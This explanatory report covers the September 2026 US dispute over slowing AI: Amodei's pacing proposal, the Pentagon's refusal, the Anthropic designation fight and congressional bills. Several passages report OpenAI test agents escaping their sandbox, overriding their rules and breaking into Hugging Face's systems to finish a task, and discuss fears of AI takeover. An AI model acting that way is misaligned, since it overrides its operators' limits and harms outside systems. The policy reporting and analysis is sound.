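# Congressional criticism of the Pentagon's refusal to slow military AI (September 2026)

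## Military AI and the call for a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, the heads of four leading AI companies said the industry should develop its most capable models more slowly. Pentagon officials, including Air Force Secretary Troy Meink, refused to slow military AI. They argued that a slower pace would let US adversaries gain ground, according to a 17 September report in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*. Several members of Congress objected in separate exchanges about weapons, targeting and the lack of a federal law on AI.

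### The Pentagon's use of AI by September 2026

The Pentagon (the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) had been trying all year to deploy AI faster. In January it adopted a strategy for an "AI-first" force, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented in a speech at the Texas headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The speech was mainly about speed. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth gave the department's digital and AI office 30 days to define measures of "AI deployment velocity" for its leading projects, and told it to report at least monthly after that. The armed services also had 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data. Hegseth also promised data centres on military land.

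Hegseth also said in the speech that barriers in data sharing, security approval, testing and evaluation, and contracting would now count as operational risks. He set up a "barrier removal SWAT team" with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute and to take other delays to the deputy secretary. Much of the later argument with Congress is about how to weigh the time testing takes against the military's need to find out whether a system works.

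Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI" as truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the law, dropping the earlier concern with equity. He added that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

The most widely available product of this effort is GenAI.mil, an internal website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. Hegseth announced it in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, and said in January that Grok, from Musk's company xAI, would join within the month. By September the site also had OpenAI's ChatGPT. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, spoke to anonymous officials who used the site, and their accounts differed. One had told staff to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another paid for a commercial model at home and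 finished in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, this official could not connect the models to an inbox or build AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. (In July a GenAI.mil task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents, so access may have varied.) Two officials cannot represent the whole department, but the second one's complaint was about the military's own networks, and newer models would not fix those.

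The military uses the Maven Smart System, a software platform made by Palantir, to gather intelligence and to identify and rank targets, as it did in Iran.

### Amodei's call and its backers

A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, with a public warning of possible catastrophe from AI. On 10 September, two days before the company heads made their request, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief technology officer had dismissed the warning.

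Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei feared that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

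Amodei's second reason was an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but he reasoned that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic harm. He worried that in six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He saw the problem as extending beyond OpenAI, since milder accidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

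He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each company that builds frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of the others.
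2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that those governments comply.

Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought that calls in 2023 for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He believed that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

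Amodei also set a limit on slowing down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes his argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow by more, he argues, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. Pentagon officials would use a similar argument against a slowdown. Amodei and the officials thus agree that falling behind China would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether the United States can give up some of its lead for the sake of safety.

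Support came within hours. Musk, who had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies need to "pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. These short posts committed their writers to very little, except for Altman. Berkowitz (2026) reported that day, in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, that he had said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. She also wanted a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

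Critics saw self-interest in the call. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making a case for concentrating economic and technological power in Anthropic. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on technology, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to shape the rules in its own favour. The dare has some force against companies that could act now but prefer to wait for a law, though less against Amodei's essay, because he had taken his first step without waiting and had explained why the second requires several companies to act together.

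Trump rejected the slowdown, and the Pentagon's refusal followed his position. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes Trump's rejection to his view that the United States is in a contest with China over AI and wins by regulating little.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He again called a pause infeasible and undesirable. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by the news site Axios, the outline includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and Sacks again responded with the charge of regulatory capture.

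### Three meanings of "slow"

In the arguments that followed, people used "slow" to mean three different things. The first is companies training more capable models less quickly, which Amodei asked for. The second is the military putting existing models to use less quickly, which this report calls slower adoption. The third is more checks before use, such as tests of a system, legal review, or a rule that a person must approve each target. None of these is a moratorium, or complete halt. Amodei was not pushing for one, but Berkowitz notes that Senator Bernie Sanders was that month, along with a ban on the most advanced AI.

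The distinction matters because the Pentagon mostly buys its frontier models. It runs commercial models on its classified systems as well as on GenAI.mil, Vincent reports. If the companies trained new models more slowly, the military would wait longer for the next generation, but it could still spread the current one through every command. If the Pentagon adopted AI more cautiously, the companies would hardly slow down, because they have many other customers. Amodei's three steps do not involve the armed forces giving up any model they already have.

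It is hard to say how much the Pentagon would lose if AI companies slowed down. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week, and that relying on a supplier that fell behind would put troops at a disadvantage. But if all American companies slowed together, none would fall behind another, and the Pentagon would lose only if a foreign competitor caught up. The official with the four-hour task had a different problem, which was that a military network could not make full use of models already on sale.

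Checks before use also take time, though how much depends on the check. A month of tests on a targeting system is a much smaller loss than a year without model development, so the prospect of Chinese competition is a much weaker argument against the tests. Some checks fall into both categories. If Congress let the government block unsafe frontier models, as Heck proposed, the Pentagon could not buy a blocked model either, unless the law made an exception for it.

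The leaders of four AI companies endorsed pacing on 12 September. Three of those companies, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, are the suppliers of GenAI.mil, which is awkward for the officials who refused to slow down. The Pentagon was removing the fourth, Anthropic, from its systems that same month.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic had once been the favoured supplier. Claude was the first frontier model in the government's classified networks, where it arrived through work with Palantir and Amazon, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*. The relationship broke down in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that suppliers allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic still would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack targets without human intervention. Neither limit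 concerns the pace of development, so this dispute is separate from the later argument about a slowdown, although Anthropic is central to both.

In February Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, and Anthropic sued. The government normally reserves that label for foreign adversaries, and in practice it stops defense contractors from doing business with the company.

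The courts have since ruled both ways. Michael explained in September that the Pentagon had made the designation under two different laws, and that only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear a challenge under one of them. The dispute was therefore split into two cases. In the summer, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic and found the Pentagon's actions troubling and retaliatory. In September, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

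Seventeen former national security officials asked the full D.C. Circuit on 20 October to rehear the case. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. Vincent reports that the officials called the security rationale a pretext, because the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before it produced any formal justification. They also warned that the panel's reading now governs every U.S. defense contractor, since no other court can revisit it. In late October the appeals ruling and the designation both still stood, and the full court had not yet said whether it would rehear the case.

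The Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers by 10 September, without waiting for the judges to rule, and Michael expected it to finish by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier. Michael said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, though he was hardly neutral. He also conceded that the Pentagon had made a mistake, unrelated to the dispute, by relying on a single model.

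Other parts of the national security establishment found the break harder. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) describes a mid-July letter from the Air Force telling contractors to remove all Anthropic products from their software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month, the contractors learned that they could disregard the letter for the time being. The National Security Agency, the Pentagon's code-breaking and cybersecurity arm, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model because finding and patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would have been much harder without it. The Pentagon took on the work of replacing a supplier whose models were already deep in its systems to keep its freedom to decide how it uses AI, so its position is hard to explain as simply a preference for speed.

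### What Congress can do

Congress has several ways to influence the Pentagon, of differing force. Committees can call officials to hearings and question them in public. Members can write letters, which are easy to send but which officials may answer late or vaguely. Congress can pass laws, usually through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. It can withhold money or forbid the Pentagon to spend it on a given purpose. It can also have the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit a program. The GAO's recommendations do not bind the department, but its reports give lawmakers facts they cannot easily get themselves.

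Congress can compel the Pentagon only through a law or a condition on funding. This matters more than usual here because Hegseth's team may waive requirements that rest on the department's own policy, so lawmakers who want a lasting check on military AI have reason to write it into statute. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues for doing so in the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. The think tank is concerned more with how the military develops and uses AI than with how fast companies train new models.

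In September, Congress lacked the votes to pass such a law because it was divided and most Republicans followed Trump in opposing new rules. Lawmakers had been criticizing the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy since at least August, as Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. After the November midterm elections, Democrats are set to take control of both the House and the Senate in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be able to pass an AI bill. Trump could still veto it, and an override requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

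## The Air Force secretary's refusal and the senators who objected

The Pentagon's critics in Congress lacked the votes to pass a law, so at first they could do little more than object in public. In mid-September Politico quoted Air Force Secretary Troy Meink on the AI race. On 17 September Népszava summarised his remarks, along with criticism from Senators Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Bernie Sanders of Vermont.

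Népszava printed all of these remarks in Hungarian, so their sense is clear but their original English wording is not. The newspaper credits Politico for Meink's words and does not say where the senators made theirs, so the three men may not have been answering one another. At least one other detail seems inaccurate. The newspaper attributes to a former Anthropic employee an estimate that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within ten years, but Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026) attributes a very similar figure to Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, who wrote in support of the former employee, Jacob Coxon.

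### Meink's argument

Meink is the civilian head of the Air Force and Space Force. He has a large say in how those two services buy and use AI, but he does not make AI policy for the whole Pentagon.

He said that winning the AI race and staying ahead is probably one of the most important things the United States has to do, for its economy as well as its military, and that the country cannot lose. Népszava does not say where or on what day he spoke, but it reports that the remarks were published after Amodei's call for a slowdown, which puts publication between 12 and 17 September.

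Meink is the only Pentagon official Népszava names. The newspaper attributes the argument that a slower pace would help US adversaries to the department as a whole, and it does not report that Meink or anyone else at the Pentagon mentioned China. President Trump did mention China on 13 September, when he told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that the United States was ahead of it and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

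Which adversary Meink had in mind makes some difference. The United States and China are the two leaders in AI, so a slowdown by American companies alone could let China close the gap. It would help Iran much less, since Iran builds no frontier models.

The Pentagon had held this position for months. On 30 April, Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We absolutely have to stay ahead." He said AI gave the military an advantage in many areas, including "targeting cycles", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Lee (2026) reports that some Democratic lawmakers were already worried that the military was ignoring guardrails for the sake of speed. By September, the heads of the companies that build the models had joined those asking for caution.

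Both of Meink's remarks are about how much is at stake. The leader in a high-stakes race can still have some room to slow down, which is roughly what Amodei had argued. To rule out a slowdown, Meink also needs the department's claim that adversaries would gain from it, and the strength of that claim depends on the size of the American lead. Népszava reports no estimate of that lead from Meink.

It is also unclear what he was refusing. Népszava describes the Pentagon as unwilling to slow AI development in general and military AI in particular. The Pentagon can decide only whether to slow military AI, since it buys its frontier models from private companies.

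### Blumenthal's objection

Blumenthal is a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon. He said that an AI system could get out of control, break into websites and damage other systems, and that this applied to the Pentagon as much as to any other organisation. He added that the Pentagon can be very good at assessing risks but has so far avoided its responsibility to do so here.

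His description closely resembles the accident at Hugging Face in July. Népszava adds that OpenAI's agents broke out because they could not otherwise solve their assigned task, and that they overrode their own program's rules and used what they found at Hugging Face to finish it. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, says the agents coordinated the attack. No foreign government or criminal was behind it. The agents did the damage while working on an ordinary assignment, and an organisation that looks only for hostile outsiders could easily miss such a fault.

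Blumenthal's remark fits two possible dangers to the Pentagon. Somebody else's agents could break into military networks, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, or the Pentagon's own agents could exceed the limits their users set. The second is becoming more realistic as staff learn to build agents on GenAI.mil. A classified network with no internet connection would keep a runaway agent from reaching outside systems, but the agent might do more serious damage inside.

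Blumenthal said that the Pentagon knows how to do this work and has not done it. His compliment makes the complaint harder to dismiss, since he did not accuse the military of incompetence or of misunderstanding the technology. If he is right, the remedy does not have to wait for new research or for companies to slow down.

There is some evidence for his charge. In January Hegseth had listed testing and evaluation among the areas where his staff should remove barriers. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the GAO found the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The vacancies also slightly weaken Blumenthal's compliment, since an office with three people may not be able to assess much even if its staff want to.

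Some senior officers do take the problem seriously. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of U.S. Special Operations Command, said in May that he could imagine AI choosing which targets to hit, but that people would first have to trust it to use force "only where we intend it to be delivered." Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) contrasts his remarks with Hegseth's push for speed. Bradley was talking about weapons and Blumenthal about runaway software, but both want the military to know how a system will behave before relying on it. But Bradley's remarks do not show that the department has carried out the assessments.

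Népszava reports no specific request from Blumenthal, such as a deadline, a bill or a written report to his committee. His complaint implies that the Pentagon should assess for itself the risk of losing control of AI. That would probably mean testing whether AI agents stay within their permissions before deploying them on a military network, recording what they do there, and deciding in advance who can shut them down.

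### Whether the Pentagon answered him

Meink responded to the call for a slowdown but not to Blumenthal's point. According to Népszava, Blumenthal did not ask the military to use less AI or the companies to build it more slowly. A person can believe both that the United States must not lose the AI race and that the Pentagon should find out whether its agents are safe.

Meink did not say that assessments would take long enough for the country to lose its lead, though his defenders could reply that they do take time. An agent that damaged the military's own networks would also cause delays, perhaps far longer than the test that could have caught the fault.

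If Blumenthal was thinking of attacks from outside, a better reply is that staying ahead reduces the risk. The best defence against a hostile or runaway AI may be a more capable one that finds and repairs weaknesses first, and the National Security Agency already uses Anthropic's Mythos model in this way. Staying ahead does not help much with the Pentagon's own agents, because a more capable agent with the same faults can do more harm.

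Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, had come closest to giving a Pentagon answer on risk a few days earlier, at a defense industry conference in Washington on 10 September. Yang's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”*, reports his remarks more fully. Michael was responding to Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which had drawn more than 150 million views. He attributed such warnings to a fear of change and of data centres. He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact between companies and the government could reduce the possible harms.

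Michael's list leaves most of the work to the companies and includes no assessment by the Pentagon, which fits Blumenthal's complaint fairly well. But Michael was talking about human extinction, a much larger claim than Blumenthal's, and a few conference remarks are weak evidence of what the department's testers do. He also made the remarks before Amodei's call, so they cannot be a reply to it.

Markets and industry cooperation are also poorly suited to addressing the risk Blumenthal raised. A company has commercial reasons to keep its agents from attacking its customers, and it can learn from accidents at other companies. But it cannot easily see what its model does on a classified network. At the conference, Michael repeated the Pentagon's demand to use suppliers' software for every lawful purpose, without restrictions. If the Pentagon wants suppliers to have so little say over how their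 software is used, it takes on more of the duty to check that software.

### Sanders's case for a slowdown

Sanders is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats in the Senate. He is not on the Armed Services Committee, but is the senior member on the Democratic side of the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. His long-standing argument against rapid AI development is that it could destroy a large number of American jobs. Népszava says that other members of Congress have since joined him in calling for a slowdown, but does not name them.

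Meink counted leadership in AI among the country's main economic tasks, but Sanders is more concerned with who would benefit. In a call with reporters before a trip to California, he said the issue went beyond higher electricity prices from data centres to "who will essentially control this transformative technology." He asked whether Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and other billionaires would make all the money or whether AI would improve ordinary people's lives, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Meink's point about the race does not answer this concern, because the United States could beat China in AI and still leave millions of its own workers worse off. Michael came closer to the subject on 10 September, when he mentioned predictions that 40% of Americans would lose their jobs, but only as an example of the gloom he was rejecting.

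By September Sanders wanted more than a slowdown. Information Age reports that he praised the company heads' call but said it was "not enough". He compared the situation to a car racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough and "you hit the brakes". He wanted Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a treaty that would pause AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

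Sanders makes two arguments about AI, one about jobs and one about catastrophe, and they support different policies. If the danger is unemployment, a slowdown helps because it gives workers more time to retrain and governments more time to arrange support, but a permanent ban would be hard to justify on those grounds alone. If AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, delaying it by two years is only a small improvement, and a halt makes more sense. His use of both arguments may explain why Népszava described him as wanting a slowdown in the same week that he called one inadequate.

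Neither Népszava nor Information Age reports him saying anything specifically about military AI. A treaty like the one he proposed would still affect the Pentagon, because a pause would cut off its supply of new frontier models. The treaty's terms would determine whether the military could keep using the models it already had.

Unlike a slowdown by American companies alone, his proposal addresses Meink's objection that adversaries would gain ground while the United States held back. China would hold back too under a treaty that both countries kept. Coxon made a similar suggestion on American television, saying that the two countries should find it easy to cooperate on slowing down because researchers in China are looking at the same problems. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that only about half a dozen companies would need to take part,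 and that the Chinese Communist Party also had an interest in keeping AI under human control.

An AI treaty with China would not be easy, because each government would need a way to check that the other was complying, and a secret training project is harder to detect than a missile silo. China's leaders also seem to regard AI as a contest. RTL Today reports that on 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article that called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and warned that foreign powers could use it to threaten social order. Chen named hacking models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That worry might make China want a treaty more, or it might make China want to catch up first.

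Reuters had reported that lower-level American and Chinese officials would meet in mid-September to discuss AI risks, and Xi was due in Washington on 24 September. The agenda was expected to be modest, with possible cooperation on watching for cyberattacks by AI and on sharing information between the two countries' laboratories. On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026). The speech did not strictly exclude a treaty between two countries, which is not quite the same as control by an international body, but it made a pause on Sanders's terms very unlikely.

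### What each critic wanted from the Pentagon

Sanders wanted development to stop, for reasons that had little to do with the armed forces, while Blumenthal wanted the armed forces to assess a risk. Népszava does not report that Blumenthal wanted a slowdown. The third member of Congress it mentions, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries of New York, wanted Congress to immediately pass a law that would slow development and set new safety rules.

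People outside Congress disagreed along similar lines. Karin Verspoor, who heads the computing school at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that slowing development could hold back good uses of AI. She preferred to focus on governance and on deciding which uses are acceptable. Someone with that view could oppose the slowdown and still agree with Blumenthal.

The Pentagon could not pass Jeffries's law or grant Sanders his treaty, which the president would have to negotiate and two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve. But it could start assessing its own AI agents immediately, without permission from Congress, the companies or China, so Blumenthal was the critic it could most easily have satisfied. The argument that the race cannot be lost is also weakest against him.

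### Trump's assurance about human control

Trump sided with the Pentagon. According to Népszava, he considers the fears unfounded because advanced AI will remain under human control. The newspaper gives no date or setting. The closest match is a series of six posts he made on his platform Truth Social on 14 September. In one of them he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the latest hoax was the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". He thought this idea was even wilder than global warming, which he also considers a scam. The day before, in Doonbeg, he had told reporters that "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen."

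In the posts, he also explained his confidence by writing that AI needs no control or guardrails except "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He said that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and cited his administration's treatment of Amodei as an example of stopping AI people from doing bad things. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) quotes these passages at length.

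Trump describes control over companies, but Blumenthal was worried about control over the systems themselves, which controlling the companies does not guarantee. OpenAI was subject to American law in July, just as it was in September, and its agents escaped anyway. Prosecutors can punish a company after an accident, which may make other companies more careful, but they cannot stop an agent that is already inside somebody's network. The threat of prosecution is even weaker when the agent belongs to the Pentagon, because the government would have to police itself.

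Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI on the same day as Trump's posts. The New Daily reports that the code would require the company's models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways that people can understand. Microsoft planned to use it in training future models after six weeks of public comment. The company evidently thought that engineers have to build human control into AI, though the code doesn't guarantee that models will follow it.

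Trump's tone softened a little over the next two weeks. On 21 September he floated an "AI Force" and wrote that the government would "cherish" AI and "watch over it, as it grows", while "looking for BAD" (Graham, 2026, *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry*). On 29 September he announced that he and the heads of leading AI companies had signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as self-policing. External reviews resemble the first step that Amodei had proposed, so the president had accepted part of what he had mocked two weeks earlier. The military will also benefit if the reviews find faults in a model before the Pentagon buys it, but these reviews cannot replace testing how an agent behaves on the military's own networks, with the data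 and permissions it would have there.

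## Hakeem Jeffries's demand for a law and the Republican leaders' answer

Hakeem Jeffries leads the House Democrats, who were in the minority in September. He could demand a law, but in practice only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could put one to a vote.

Jeffries made the demand on Sunday 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. On ABC's *This Week*, he called for action to "slow down the pace of development in order to protect the American people", and pointed out that the companies' own chiefs now saw the need. AI would be a high priority when House Democrats met that Tuesday, according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). On the day of the meeting, Prior's *Hakeem Jeffries Calls On Congress To Act 'Immediately' On AI Regulation* (2026) reported his call for Congress to move without delay, probably the one Népszava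 describes.

On ABC, Jeffries was talking about the companies, although Népszava counts him among the Pentagon's critics. He had attacked the Pentagon over AI before, during its quarrel with Anthropic, but on different grounds. In *Leader Jeffries Statement on Trump Administration's Attack on Civil Liberties*, from his office, he accused Trump and the department of wanting to use AI to spy on American citizens.

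### The dispute over the recess

On 16 September, 107 House Democrats wrote to Johnson asking him to cancel the seven-week recess due to begin the next day and hold votes on AI safeguards. The recess would last until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Johnson signalled within hours that it would go ahead. Stan (2026) reports in *Action, not vacation* that Jeffries and two other party leaders made the case again on the 17th, and that Jeffries described the accident at Hugging Face.

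Democrats had an obvious interest in making Republicans look idle so close to an election, but some Republicans also wanted House votes on AI bills. Ten members who work on AI, three of them Republicans, sent House leaders a separate letter on 16 September. They called the recent accidents "warning shots" and said that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and three colleagues told reporters the same day that voluntary self-audits by AI developers were not enough.

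### Which bill Jeffries meant

Jeffries does not seem to have tied his demand to one bill. The most likely candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Lori Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. The bill would create the first federal safety rules for the most powerful AI systems. According to Trahan's office, developers would have to disclose the risks, let independent reviewers check their safety work, and tell the government about dangerous incidents.

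The FRONTIER Act turns one part of a larger draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan and Obernolte had released that draft in June. It was 269 pages long and would also have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The House Democrats' commission on AI refused to support a discussion draft, apparently this one, in a joint statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu still joined Trahan in leading the letter from the 107, so the narrower bill may have been easier for Democrats to accept.

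Other members backed a House bill from July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In the Senate, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was preparing a safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, spoke to people who considered it the only bill with a chance before 2027. Thune's involvement suggests that some Republican leaders were less wary of legislating than Johnson.

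### Whether the new rules would bind the Pentagon

Népszava reports that the proposed rules include a new review procedure and would organise the decisions of autonomous AI systems around "human judgment". It names no bill and attributes the rules to the legislature, so their connection to Jeffries is uncertain.

The review procedure resembles the independent reviews in the FRONTIER Act. The duties that Trahan's office lists for that bill include nothing like the rule on human judgment, which sounds more like military policy. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Népszava may have combined Jeffries's call with one of the weapons proposals that lawmakers wanted in the annual defense bill.

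If Jeffries meant the FRONTIER Act, the law would bind companies. It would affect the Pentagon mainly as a customer, because outsiders would have reviewed the companies that supply its models, and the government would learn of accidents that companies might otherwise not disclose. But the Pentagon would have no new duty to test its own AI agents, which Blumenthal's complaint implied it should do.

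A law requiring human judgment in the use of weapons would bind the Pentagon directly. It might change little at first, since the directive already refers to "appropriate levels" of human judgment, but Hegseth's "barrier removal" team could not waive a law. Much would depend on the wording, because "appropriate levels" could mean that a person approves every target, or only that a commander decides to launch a weapon that then finds its own target.

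The House also had the American Leadership in AI Act, which Lieu and Obernolte introduced in April. Some of its more than 20 bipartisan proposals cover how federal agencies adopt AI and manage its risks. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a way to strengthen the country's position in AI, an aim that does not fit well with Jeffries's remarks about slowing the companies.

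### What Johnson and Bessent said

Johnson gave television interviews on the same Sunday as Jeffries. He told CNN that Congress should resist imposing "some sort of emergency moratorium" and that AI companies could stop their work whenever they liked. In his view, the companies had no consensus on guardrails, and Congress was less qualified than they were to decide on them. He told NBC that he would call the House back for a vote "if we had a solution". *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports both interviews. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he also warned on CNN that "China will overlap us" (presumably meaning "overtake") if the government began to regulate AI development.

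Johnson was blunter on Tuesday 15 September, when he told reporters that a moratorium was impossible "because then we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security. He said that the companies "can self-regulate" and should go ahead if they wanted to slow down, but did not need a government order to do so. Yet Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) quotes him as saying that "you need independent auditors" and transparency from developers.

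Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said that AI laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. His remarks come second-hand from a Reuters report that Qi (2026) summarises in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Bessent's two aims conflict only if holding companies accountable slows them down. If he meant that companies should pay for harm after it happens, they could release models as quickly as before. The threat of large damages might make them more careful, but no company could pay for a catastrophe of the size Amodei feared. If Bessent meant checks before release, his position was closer to Jeffries's than to Johnson's.

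### Whether Johnson answered Jeffries

Johnson argued mostly against a moratorium, which Jeffries had not requested in his ABC interview. Jeffries wanted companies to develop AI more slowly, and the FRONTIER Act would make them accept reviews, but neither proposal includes a halt.

Johnson responded to the idea of a slowdown by saying that companies could choose one for themselves. This is hard to reconcile with his warning about China. If American companies slow down by six months, China gains the same six months whether Congress required the delay or the companies volunteered. His argument about the race is therefore an argument against any slowdown, including a voluntary one.

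He could defend the distinction by saying that companies can end a voluntary slowdown the day a Chinese rival catches up, while Congress might need a year to repeal a law. Officials who approve models also have reason to be slow, because the public will blame them for approving a dangerous model but will rarely notice if they hold back a safe one. A 30-day review could grow to several months, which could be long enough to lose the American lead if it is small. Qi cites a 2026 Stanford University index that put the overall performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A Chinese state newspaper has reason to choose such a figure, but the article also quotes a JPMorgan analysis, which found that Chinese models released over the summer came close to the American ones.

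Jeffries's side has a good argument against relying on voluntary action, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that do not, so even executives who want to slow down may keep going. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected the slowdown, according to a headline in Népszava that week, but a law would bind Meta along with the rest. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst quoted in Global Times, dismissed the American debate because he expected every company to keep going while asking the others to slow down. If he is right, Johnson's self-regulation will not work.

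Johnson's point that the companies disagree about guardrails also weakens his case, because companies that cannot agree on common rules are unlikely to adopt them voluntarily. Under the FRONTIER Act, independent reviewers would examine the companies, so Congress would not need to settle every technical question.

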